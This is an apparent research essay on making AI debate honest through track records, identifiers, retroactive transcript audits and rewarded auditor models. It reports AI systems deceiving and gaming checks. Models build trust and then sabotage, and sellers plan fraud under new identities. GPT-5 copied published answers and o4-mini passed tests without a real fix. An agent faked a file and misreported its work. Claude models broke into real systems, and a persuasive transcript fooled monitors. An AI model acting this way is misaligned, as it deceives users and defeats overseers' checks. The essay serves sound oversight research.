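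Designers could easily overlook the need for someone to punish dishonesty. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes experiments in which language models played both dishonest experts and their customers. Repeated dealings did little to restrain the experts because the customers didn't punish them.

### Three uses for a record

The simplest design is to show the judge the debater's record, for example that auditors checked 200 of Bob's claims and found 12 false. Courts are wary of this kind of evidence. US federal rules let a lawyer ask a witness about past lies but mostly forbid other evidence of them, apart from criminal convictions, partly to keep the trial focused on the case.

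A second design weights each debater's testimony by the debater's track record. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) does this for models that work as a team. After each answer, the system divides a reward among the models according to how much each contributed, and adjusts their credibility scores accordingly. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, have had their past claims checked, and 90% of Alice's were true and 60% of Bob's. If they contradict each other and one of them must be right, the judge should give Alice an 86% chance of being right, provided that their errors are independent and the new claim resembles the old ones.

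A new question may not resemble the ones on which a debater built its record. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models announce what they would do in a game before doing it. The same model ranged from perfect honesty to near-total deviation from its announcements, depending on the game, so a good record on passport times may be weak evidence of a debater's honesty on medical questions. Weighting debaters' arguments by their records also weakens the debate. If the judge distrusts Bob, Alice can lie more safely, because Bob's objections count for less even when he is right.

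The remaining option is for the operator to suspend or retrain debaters with bad records. The judge never sees the record, so both sides start each debate with equal credibility. But the operator has to choose a threshold. Suppose it suspends any debater with more than five false claims in 100 checked. It would suspend 94% of debaters whose claims are false 10% of the time, but also 8% of honest debaters that are mistaken about 3% of their claims.

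### When a good name is worth keeping

Suppose a lie wins Bob a debate he would otherwise lose, and any exposure comes after the verdict, so he keeps the win. Let *g* be his gain from the lie, *p* the chance of exposure, *b* the number of extra wins per debate that he gets from being trusted, and *δ* the chance, after each debate, that there will be another. The future value of being believed is *δb*/(1 − *δ*), and honesty pays when

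*g* < *p* × *δb*/(1 − *δ*).

If trust raises Bob's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and *δ* is 95%, he can expect 19 more debates, so his reputation is worth 1.9 wins. That is enough to deter a lie that gains him one win if exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is 50%, he loses an average of 0.95 wins by lying, slightly less than he gains. At the 3% chance of exposure used earlier for spot-checks, his reputation would have to be worth more than 33 wins to deter the lie, which would require over 330 further debates.

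Losing a reputation works like a fine, but designers can't simply make the loss larger. They would have to give the debater a longer career or make the judge rely more on reputation, and a judge who relies heavily on reputation gives less attention to arguments.

The condition also assumes that Bob never knows which debate is his last. In a known final debate, he has no future reputation to protect. If he will lie in that debate regardless, honesty in the one before it gains him nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier debate. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that this result depends on everyone being certain of each other's motives. If the judge thinks there is even a small chance that Bob is honest by nature, Bob may gain by acting as if he were, at least until the last few debates.

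### Does repetition matter in a zero-sum game?

According to Irving and colleagues, past debates don't change optimal play, because a debater in a zero-sum game can do as well by treating each debate separately. Repetition helps players who can reward each other for good behaviour, but if Alice rewarded her opponent Bob for restraint, she would lose exactly as much as he gained.

This holds if each verdict depends only on the debate in front of the judge. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob will debate twice before the same judge. Bob has no honest case in the first debate, and if he lies, there is an 80% chance that the lie is exposed in time and he loses. Each of them has a 50% chance of winning the second debate. If the judge forgets the first debate, Bob wins an average of 0.5 debates by conceding it and 0.7 by lying. If the judge remembers, and an exposed lie cuts Bob's chance of winning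 the second debate to 20%, he wins an average of only 0.46 by lying.

Every win for Bob is still a loss for Alice, so the series as a whole remains zero-sum. But the judge's memory joins the two games into one, so the best move in the first depends on the second. The 2018 remark is right about threats and promises between the debaters, but it doesn't cover a judge who remembers earlier games, and designers can choose to use such a judge.

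### Spending a good name

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. At some point, the adviser may do best to use that credibility to deceive. Bob's reputation was worth 1.9 wins to him, so he would protect it in ordinary debates but would gain by lying in a debate with five times the usual stakes, even if he were sure to be exposed afterwards.

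A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models AI agents that handle other people's money and can abandon one identity for another. Suppose an agent earns a 2% fee on the money it handles and could steal 30% of it. Leaving future income aside, stealing from $1,000 gains $280 more than honest work, and stealing from $100,000 gains $28,000 more. If starting again under a new identity costs $500, that cost deters the first theft but not the second. The trusted agent also has more future income to lose, which gives it a reason to stay honest. Gatta and colleagues would add a deposit that grows with the sum entrusted, though tying up money makes honest work less profitable. In debate, designers could raise the fine for more important questions.

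Language models sometimes build trust to exploit it later. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon, a game in which secret traitors try to sabotage a team's missions. In games with medium or high reasoning effort, traitors let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 games out of 12. With low effort, they did so in none of six matched games and in 36% of 76 others. The samples are small, but the trend gives some reason to doubt that a more capable debater will value its reputation more.

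Designers could start a debater on minor questions and raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find in *Starting small to communicate* that growing stakes can keep communication honest when one side may be hiding a bias, because that side always has more to gain by waiting to act on it. In their model the hidden bias belongs to the person receiving advice, so the result applies only loosely to debate. Growing stakes also leave the most important question until last, when a debater no longer gains by waiting.

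Auditors shouldn't check debaters with good records less often either. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate an online market and assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully. To deter all sellers equally, the penalty per complaint has to be about 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest. Debate auditors choose what to check, so they can avoid this problem by not lowering the audit rate for trusted debaters.

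### Discarding a bad name

Someone with a bad reputation may take a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study a large group of players who meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, two who cheat get nothing, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. Cheating a cooperator therefore gains a player 1 extra point. But if everyone can recognise the cheater and cheat them back in the next round, the cheater gets −1 in that round instead of 1. Cooperation then holds as long as each player has no more than a 50% chance of leaving after each round.

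This punishment fails when players can freely change names. Friedman and Resnick propose imposing dues on newcomers, meaning that established players sometimes take advantage of them. A cheat who changes names then faces the dues again. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, dues lower the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95, and honest newcomers bear most of the loss. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large group whose members make occasional mistakes. In AI debate, the dues might consist of auditing a debater with a new label more often and having the judge give its arguments less weight.

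*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sellers played by GPT-4o thought of changing names without any hint to do so. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a good product and $6 for passing off a poor one as good. Asked before they acted, all the sellers said they planned to exploit the final rounds, and 63% said they planned to return under a new identity, though the questions may have encouraged these plans. With buyer ratings alone, there were about 46 fraudulent sales per run. The number fell to 14 when sellers could also stake $8 on a listing, which a buyer could claim by showing that the listing was false. The stake works even in the last round because it doesn't depend on the seller expecting future sales. It helped much less when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war.

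In training, a debater can't rename itself, because the developer assigns the labels. But a company could later make slight changes to a model with a bad record and offer it to outside operators as a new one. Friedman and Resnick suggest that a trusted intermediary could give each person a single identifier that nobody can replace. This is feasible for people, but an intermediary for AI models would first have to decide how much a model must change to count as a different one.

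### Identifiers for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a unique identifier for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session with one user. The identifier would link to information such as safety documentation and past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. One part would name the system and the other the instance. If the underlying model changed, the system part would change too, and a fine-tuned model would get a new identifier that links back to the original.

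When a conversation splits into branches, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to its ancestor. This would suit cross-examination, where auditors need to know which restored copy produced each statement.

An attacker could forge an identifier or attach someone else's to its own system, so Chan and colleagues suggest digital signatures and methods for tying an identifier to a particular output. These measures can't stop an owner from lending out an identifier, and they can't ensure that anyone reads the record or that it is accurate. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the safety document it published with the first.

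*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet. Debates run by a single developer need only local identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let operators restrict one harmful agent without stopping the rest, but warns that the identifier could be stolen.

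Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a draft standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain. It provides public registries of agents' identities and of the feedback they receive, so anyone can read an agent's history. But an operator can still escape a bad record by registering a new agent, the problem Friedman and Resnick identified, because the standard doesn't require agents to be tied to a known person or company.

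### One name for many copies

A thousand copies of a debater can argue at once. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that agents from the same release share the same hash, a digital fingerprint of the weights, so the hash identifies the release and not the individual agent. A separate name for each copy would last for only one debate and have no future value. The track record therefore has to belong to the model version, and all the copies share it.

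Copies that share a name can lie many times before auditors publish any results. Suppose a version will take part in 20,000 debates, and the first 10,000 finish before the first results appear. Trust is again worth 0.1 wins per debate, so ruining the name loses the copies 1,000 wins over the second half. If they tell 1,000 successful lies in the first half, they make up for that loss. Every further successful lie is a gain, because they can ruin the name only once. Auditors can prevent this by publishing results quickly or by adding a fine for each lie.

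Self-play makes matters worse, because both debaters are the same model and share the same record. A bad record lowers the judge's trust in both equally and doesn't change either's chance of winning, so *b* is zero. Giving the two sides separate names wouldn't help, since their records would differ mainly by luck.

Such differences can be misleading, as Ellawela's experiment with the game Avalon shows. All five players were copies of GPT-5.1, yet over 50 games they acquired distinct reputations, and the two best-regarded players joined about 46% more mission teams than the two worst-regarded. Their memories of earlier games may have made them behave a little differently. But the game assigned roles at random, so a player's past loyalty revealed nothing about which side it was on in the next game, and one player warned the others that relying on past games "can be a trap".

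Keeping a separate record for each role is more promising. A critic and a solver trained from one model can develop different habits, as happened with the Google DeepMind critic that rarely conceded. Designers could also match the debater against an older version of itself or another company's model, or withhold the record from the judge and use it only to decide whether to retrain the debater.

Each round of training changes a debater's weights, so its track record then describes a slightly different model. If the operator wipes the record at every update, no reputation can form. If the operator keeps everything, a newly dishonest model inherits the reputation of its honest predecessor. A compromise is to discount old results gradually. If each result counts 10% less after every update, one from ten updates ago counts for 35% as much as a new one, and one from 50 updates ago for about 0.5%.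 Reputation is therefore better suited to a debater already in use, whose weights may stay fixed for months, than to one in training.

### Training that sees one debate at a time

Debate training normally rewards each episode separately, so it reinforces a lie that wins without counting the trust the debater later loses. This amounts to setting *δ* to zero in the condition for honesty, so no reputation is valuable enough to deter lying.

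Designers could estimate how much trust a lie would lose and deduct it immediately, but that is just a fine. Or they could treat a series of 20 debates as one episode, show the debater its record throughout, and reward the total number of wins. An early lie that gained one win would then lose the debater 1.9 wins if exposure were certain, leaving it 0.9 wins worse off than if it had been honest. But in 20 even debates, luck alone typically moves the total by about 2.2 wins, so the algorithm would need many series to learn that honesty wins more.

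A model might also respond to its record by reasoning about it, without any training. Yang and colleagues tested this with four models acting as merchants, whose ratings and sales fell when buyers complained about invented product features. The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues then added a short note, shown only after a merchant's rating had fallen, that told it to reconsider what it had been doing but didn't mention honesty. When the merchants kept this note in memory, the share of their added claims that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general note given at the same moments had almost no effect. Explaining in every round how invention leads to lost sales left the invented share near 50%.

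These merchants seem to have needed help connecting a loss to their own conduct, and judges may need help as well. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of cooperation between language models, found that reputation sustained cooperation much less well than repeated play with the same partner. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. An AI judge shown a debater's record could misuse it similarly, so designers would have to test how the judge responds to records before relying on it.

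### Suspending a debater

Unlike a lawyer who loses a licence, a suspended AI debater has no income or clients to lose, and its weights stay on disk unchanged. Nobody knows whether a model could mind being suspended.

Suspending a dishonest debater is useful even if it doesn't deter lying, because the debater can't mislead a judge while it is switched off. Similarly, American courts usually describe the purpose of lawyer discipline as protecting the public.

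A lasting track record could also deter a model that plans ahead and wants to stay in use. But that model would have a goal besides winning debates, which would give it as much reason to hide its lies as to stop lying. Designers would be encouraging a desire for self-preservation, which safety researchers generally hope models won't have.

The developer's position is more like a lawyer's. It loses revenue if operators stop using its debater, and it can't change its own name as easily as it can rename a model. It also remains after it retires the model that lied, so it has a reason to make the next one more honest, or only better at passing audits.

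## Rechecking old transcripts with stronger verifiers

Future auditors may catch lies that current ones miss. Bob might support his case for Bali with a statistical argument that no current model can fault, and a newer model might see the mistake at once. If the transcript still exists, auditors can recheck it in a retroactive audit, which could expose lies that spot-checks, cross-examination and comparisons between debates all missed. But by the time anyone finds Bob's lie, the debate he told it to win will be long over, and the developer may have retired him.

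### How a retroactive audit works

Auditors would take four steps:

1. Store the transcript, the evidence each debater had seen, the judge's instructions and verdict, and the exact version of the model.
2. Wait for something to improve. This could be a stronger judge, a new tool, or the outcome of an event that the debaters could only predict.
3. Recheck a random sample of debates, or run a cheap search over all of them and examine whatever it flags.
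4. Correct the records, then decide whether to fine or retrain anyone.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has rechecked transcripts of its own tests of AI agents, using a method it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three AI reviewers read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution to the task. They rated their confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. In old logs, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved a hacking challenge three times by looking up a published answer. On five of 498 programming tasks, o4-mini had written code that passed the tests but didn't properly fix the problem. The original graders had counted all of these as successes. CAISI recommends AI reviewers partly because spot-checks may miss behaviour this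 rare.

The AI company Anthropic carried out a much larger review in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulations. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts, but its search missed some that it should have included. In August, while preparing material for an outside investigator, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts. Anthropic then ran a simple filter for signs of internet access over 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million it flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

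Neither review involved debaters, but both show that the procedure is practical on a large scale. Anthropic's also shows why a transcript that passes one check should still be rechecked.

### Correcting a record doesn't deter a liar

Suppose designers have 1,000 old verdicts, 100 of them wrong. A new verifier overturns 60 of the wrong ones and nine (1%) of the 900 right ones. That leaves 49 errors, so a model trained on the corrected records learns from about half as many wrong verdicts, a benefit that doesn't depend on the original debaters.

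The same verifier could add more errors than it removes if the original verdicts were more accurate. If only ten of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong, it would correct six and wrongly overturn about ten correct ones, leaving 14 errors. Auditors should therefore overturn a verdict only when the new verifier is much more likely to be right than the old one. They also need to correct individual claims, because Bob may have won a debate by lying even though he was defending the right answer.

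Deterrence requires more, because the later finding has to affect how Bob argues now. Ordinary training reinforces his lie as soon as it wins the debate, and an audit that hasn't happened yet can't change that update. The audit can only help undo the habit afterwards, and only if Bob can still be trained.

### Who is left to fine

If a stronger verifier finds a lie in an old transcript and the model is still in training, designers can put the transcript back into its training data with a penalty. By then the model may have won hundreds of debates with the same lie, so they should search the records for every use of it and penalize each one. If the model has changed so much that it would no longer write anything like the old transcript, it would make more sense to ask new questions that invite the same lie and penalize the model if it still tells it.

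If the developer has retired the model, there is no model left to penalize. Anthropic's fourth incident shows how quickly this can happen. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was discovered about seven months later. By then, Anthropic described the model as an older one trained on a significantly different mix of tasks, which was one reason it had not yet investigated this incident as deeply as the others. Anthropic directed its remedies at later models, adding new tests before release and more alignment training.

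A successor trained on corrected records didn't tell the lie and isn't punished for it. If it starts from the old model's weights, it may have inherited the habit of lying, and the corrected records can help remove it. When Anthropic simulated the worst incident, two newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident. Anthropic couldn't identify a definite cause, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the review.

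### How delay shrinks a fine

Now suppose Bob does plan ahead, and knows that auditors will recheck 10% of old debates and fine him 20 wins for any lie they find. He keeps the one win that the lie gained him. Each month there is a 10% chance that the developer replaces him, and he cares 5% less about a loss for every month it is delayed. The table assumes that verifiers detect only 5% of lies like his today but will detect 95% in two years.

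| Wait before the recheck | Lies detected if rechecked | Chance Bob is still in use | Weight Bob gives the loss | Average cost of a 20-win fine | Fine needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.10 wins | 200 wins |
| 6 months | 40% | 53% | 74% | 0.31 wins | 64 wins |
| 12 months | 80% | 28% | 54% | 0.24 wins | 82 wins |
| 24 months | 95% | 8% | 29% | 0.04 wins | 452 wins |

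If auditors could detect 80% of lies immediately, a fine of 20 wins would make Bob lose 1.6 wins on average, which would easily deter him. A year's delay cuts that average loss to 0.24 wins. In this example, the best time to recheck is after six months, even though the verifier still misses most lies, because after that the chance that Bob is still around falls faster than verifiers improve. If he cared about next year as much as today, the best of the four dates would be 12 months, when a fine of 44 wins would be enough to deter him.

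The two-year recheck is the best of the four for correcting records, as long as someone still trains on the data. Designers who want both benefits should recheck some debates early and keep the transcripts for later.

As with reputation, none of these fines deters Bob if training rewards each debate separately. Designers could wait for the audit before training on a debate, so that a single reward reflects both the win and the fine. But the model would then learn from arguments made by a version of itself six months out of date.

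### If a debater cares about its successors

A debater might respond to penalties imposed after it is retired if it cared about what happens after that point. This is conjecture, since nobody has shown that debaters have such concerns. Suppose Bob, a debater, wants later models to argue as he does. If auditors find his lies, the developer will train the next model not to tell them. This gives Bob a reason to avoid detection, either by lying less or by choosing lies that no future verifier is likely to detect.

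It is just as uncertain whether a debater would act on a promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* considers how people could make credible deals with AI systems that have their own goals. A comment on it discusses one such deal, a public commitment to try to share the benefits with an AI if people later learn that it helped them at its own expense. As a counterpart to a delayed fine, debate designers could promise Bob a reward for conceding a weak case, given once an audit confirms that he was right to concede.

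The commenter thinks such a promise has some force because the people who made it would lose their reputation by breaking it. But Bob would have to believe that they had made it and would keep it. Redwood Research warns that AIs have difficulty knowing what to believe because humans have so much control. Threats have the same problem, and Bob might also reasonably doubt that anyone can fine a model that is no longer running.

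### Do stronger judges catch what weaker ones miss?

A retroactive audit is useful only if later verifiers detect more than earlier ones did. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this by having many pairs of models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to stop it. They rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, then compared these ratings with the model's general ability.

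In debates over TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, presumably because both sides improved together. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, capability made little difference in either role.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, with intermediate overseers added where they help. Their estimates were 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. A retroactive audit can do better because next year's verifier may be stronger than last year's debater. How much that helps depends on the kind of deception. When one model hid a flaw in a computer program and another looked for it, greater ability improved the searcher only slightly.

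A stronger judge is also not enough if it doesn't check anything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct after hearing from either both models or, for comparison, the solver alone. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings of models, but made no difference in the other two.

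In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and concluded that a judge has to be above some threshold of ability to benefit. They don't give a number for the threshold, which seems to vary by subject. The gpt-oss judge gained from the critic in mathematics but not in programming. Even Qwen3.5-35B, a judge above the threshold, relied heavily on the critic. Its score for telling right solutions from wrong ones was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, though some of that drop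 is probably because critics go wrong on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the opinion of a better critic.

These experiments changed the judge and the debaters together, so they don't directly show what happens when a stronger judge rereads an old transcript. But they suggest that a later verifier should try to settle a disputed claim by itself before it reads the debaters' arguments. On the mathematics problems, the weakest judge scored 0.625 when it saw only the solution and 0.575 after a full debate.

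Auditors also need to confirm that a new verifier detects lies, because a verifier can be accurate simply by trusting AIs that are usually right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a judge that accepts whatever answer an AI chooses to defend. In a quick test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate without being able to catch a single lie. The paper proposes measuring how much better a debater scores by defending the true answer than by defending the false one, and on this measure the same judge gets a zero. Auditors could give a new verifier this test on old questions whose answers are now certain.

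### Judging after the outcome is known

Sometimes auditors can check a claim against later events instead of using a stronger verifier. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one on ratings given straight after the conversation, and it learned to please shoppers, for example by falsely claiming that a television had 8K resolution. They trained another on ratings given after simulating the shopper's choice and its likely consequences.

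Two hundred people then took part in a test of the two chatbots. Straight after the conversation, participants rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. Once they learned whether the product they had bought met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. So people who can't detect a misleading answer at the time may easily recognise it later, and training on that later judgement can make a model more honest.

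The result is less encouraging for delayed fines, because Liang and colleagues simulated the future and gave the chatbot its reward during ordinary training, without a delay. Debate designers could do the same where a simulator can predict the outcome without relying on the debaters' claims, as with a missed flight or a late passport, but not for a lie that nobody can yet detect, because there is nothing to simulate. Nobody appears to have tested whether a fine that arrives months later makes debaters more honest.

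### What a later audit can get wrong

Better verifiers can't recover evidence that no longer exists. If Bob cites a web page and the auditors store only the link, the page may have changed by the time they check it. CAISI's reviewers could compare each transcript with the intended solution, but a debate auditor will often have nothing similar.

A newer model from the same family may also share the old judge's blind spots. Elasky and colleagues only paired critics with judges from the same family, and they warn that the two may tend to fail on the same problems. Auditors could reduce this risk by using another company's model as the verifier, though models trained on similar text might still share some mistakes.

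Debaters write to persuade a judge, and a persuasive transcript can mislead later readers too. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, the monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which persuaded these monitors that no real harm was occurring.

Standards can change as well. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the same transcripts showed misaligned behaviour and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. A developer can reasonably change its standards when deciding how to train the next model. Fining a debater under a standard that didn't exist when it spoke is harder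 to defend, and the US Constitution forbids criminal punishment of that kind.

Finally, an old debater may have been wrong without any way of knowing it. Suppose Bob says in March that a hotel will be open in August, and a flood closes it in July. Auditors should correct the record so that later models learn from the best available facts, but they shouldn't fine Bob, because a fine for lying depends on what he had reason to believe in March. To find out what that was, they could restore the March version of Bob and question it outside the debate, if someone has kept the weights. Anthropic did something similar when it reran its models from chosen points in old transcripts and changed the evidence they saw.

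### Deadlines for reopening a case

American law sets separate deadlines for correcting a judgment and for punishing a lie. Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court reopen a civil case if the winning side committed fraud or misrepresented the facts, or if new evidence emerges that the losing side couldn't have found in time with reasonable diligence. The losing side has to ask within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the judgment. Reopening the case can take away what the liar won, but it doesn't punish the lie. Federal prosecutors can seek punishment by charging the liar with perjury, and they generally have five years to do so.

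Rule 60 sets no deadline for challenging a judgment for "fraud on the court", which roughly means corrupting the judicial process itself. Hartford-Empire won a patent case in 1932 with the help of an article praising its technology, supposedly by an independent union leader but secretly arranged by Hartford's own side. Twelve years later, in *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court ordered the judgment undone. Courts interpret fraud on the court narrowly, and perjury by an ordinary witness usually doesn't qualify.

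For AI debate, it makes sense to reverse the two deadlines, because a fine loses most of its effect within months, while a correction is useful for as long as anyone trains on the record. Courts limit corrections largely because people need to be able to rely on a judgment, and nobody relies on a training label when building a house or paying a debt. But people may also act on the answer to a debate, and an auditor who corrects the verdict a year later doesn't help a traveller who booked the trip to Bali on Bob's advice.

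## Paying auditor models to find deception

Random spot-checks mostly examine honest claims, and checks made a year later with better tools usually come too late to deter lying. Designers could make better use of expensive checks by training another model, the auditor, to read each debate soon after the verdict and pick out likely lies, and rewarding it for each lie it finds. Unlike a debater, which gains only by exposing its opponent, the auditor can gain by exposing either side.

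### From accusation to bounty

The scheme has four steps:

1. The auditor reads a finished debate, along with the evidence each debater had seen.
2. If it suspects a lie, it files an accusation that quotes one claim and gives the evidence against it.
3. A slower and more reliable checker, such as a human expert, investigates that claim.
4. If the checker confirms the lie, the designers fine the debater and pay the auditor. If not, the auditor pays a penalty.

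The accusation has to be specific, because "Bob seems dishonest" gives the checker nothing to investigate. *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of long interactions between AI models, describes an auditor that files a structured record after the interaction ends. The record includes the severity of any deception, from 0 to 4, and its type: falsification (making something up), concealment (leaving out something relevant) or equivocation (dodging the question).

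In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the same three types but require evidence from the record for each accusation. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, under conditions that tempted them to misreport their work. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward an email with the return label attached, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion, so training on that score would have reinforced the lie.

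Their auditor also tracks what the agent knew at each point. It counts a tool's output as known only from the turn after the agent received it, and it doesn't treat an honestly reported failure as deception. A debate auditor could do the same. If Bob looked up passport times, read "two months", and then told the judge "two weeks", the record would show that he had seen the correct time, which a fact-check alone can't show.

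### How sure an auditor should be

Suppose a confirmed accusation earns the auditor *b* points and a rejected one loses it *c*. With confidence *p* in an accusation, it gains *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average by filing, which is above zero when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If an auditor model gains 9 points for a correct accusation of deception and loses 1 point for a false one, accusing raises its expected score whenever it is more than 10% confident that the accusation is correct. The threshold is 50% if the bounty and penalty are equal, and 90% if the bounty is 1 point and the penalty is 9.

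When lies are rare, even a fairly good auditor will mostly accuse honest debaters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are lies, and the auditor suspects 80% of the lies and 5% of the honest claims. If it reported every suspicion, it would accuse 80 lies and 495 honest claims, so 86% of its accusations would be false. With a bounty of 9 for each correct accusation and a penalty of 1 for each false one, it would still gain by filing all 575, because each has a 14% chance of being right. If the penalty equalled the bounty, it would file none of them.

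That many false accusations may be acceptable if the checker investigates each one before anybody pays a fine. The checker finds one lie for about every seven claims it investigates, compared with one in 100 if it picked claims at random. But if a judge or operator acted on accusations alone, they would punish about six honest claims for every lie. If the auditor accused 0.5% of honest claims instead of 5%, 38% of its accusations would be false.

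The same auditor's results would vary widely from model to model. Zhang and colleagues found that nine models had deception rates between 0% and 25%. The table applies the auditor's 80% and 5% to four of them.

| Model | Tasks with deception | Accusations that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.2% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | none |

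### When there is little left to find

Fines that make lies rarer also make looking for them less profitable. Suppose that reading a record costs the auditor 0.2 points in computing time, a bounty is worth 20 points, and the auditor finds 80% of lies. The auditor gains by reading only if more than 1.25% of records contain a lie. If fines bring that down to one in 1,000, the auditor earns an average of 0.016 points in bounties per record, which is less than the 0.2 points it spends. Once it stops reading, debaters can lie safely again. Some misbehaviour therefore has to remain at the equilibrium that Agarwal and colleagues describe, because otherwise nobody would gain by auditing.

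Training can make an AI auditor stop looking for lies, much as boredom can with a human auditor. If only one record in 1,000 contains a lie, an auditor that never accuses anyone is right 99.9% of the time and is never penalized, so training would rarely push it to do anything else.

In 2015, Luu and co-authors described a similar problem, the "verifier's dilemma", in blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind Bitcoin and Ethereum. Computers called miners compete to add the next batch of transactions and are supposed to check each other's batches for free. A miner that checks carefully falls behind, while one that skips the check may build on an invalid batch. According to Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, the dilemma temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

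TrueBit lets people pay strangers to run large computations. If it paid others simply to check the answers, they could collect the money without checking. If it paid them only for finding errors, they would have no reason to check unless they expected to find some. So TrueBit pays for errors and also makes sure that errors exist, by forcing the solver to submit a wrong answer about once in 1,000 tasks.

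The solver first commits to one right and one wrong answer. A random draw, which the solver can't predict, then decides which one to publish. Verifiers must decide whether to challenge the published answer before they learn whether an error was forced. A verifier who challenges a forced error wins a jackpot, and the customer still gets the right answer. A verifier who challenges a correct answer loses a deposit, half of which goes to the solver.

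Forced errors and jackpots are expensive. If forced errors come once in 1,000 tasks, the jackpot has to cover the cost of about 1,000 checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation to fund verification. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping both. Several solvers would each submit an answer, and a dispute would start if they disagreed, so everyone would have to do the work. Debate designers could similarly give one record to two auditors and investigate where they differ, though two copies of the same model might miss the same lies.

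### Planting lies in debate records

Debate designers can borrow TrueBit's idea by planting known lies in some records. If 2% of records in the example above contained a planted lie, the auditor would earn an average of 0.32 points per record, more than the 0.2 it gives up to read one, even if real debaters never lied.

Planted lies can also be used to estimate the auditor's detection rate. If it finds 160 of 200 planted lies, the rate is about 80%. If it also finds eight real lies, it has probably missed about two more, provided that real lies are as easy to find as planted ones.

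A debate with a planted lie must be a separate copy, so that nobody trains a debater on it or fines Bob for words he never wrote. It must also read like a real debate. If someone changes Bob's "two months" to "two weeks" afterward, Alice's reply will still refer to two months, and the auditor may learn to look for mismatched replies instead of lies. It would be better to insert the lie during the debate and let both debaters continue from there.

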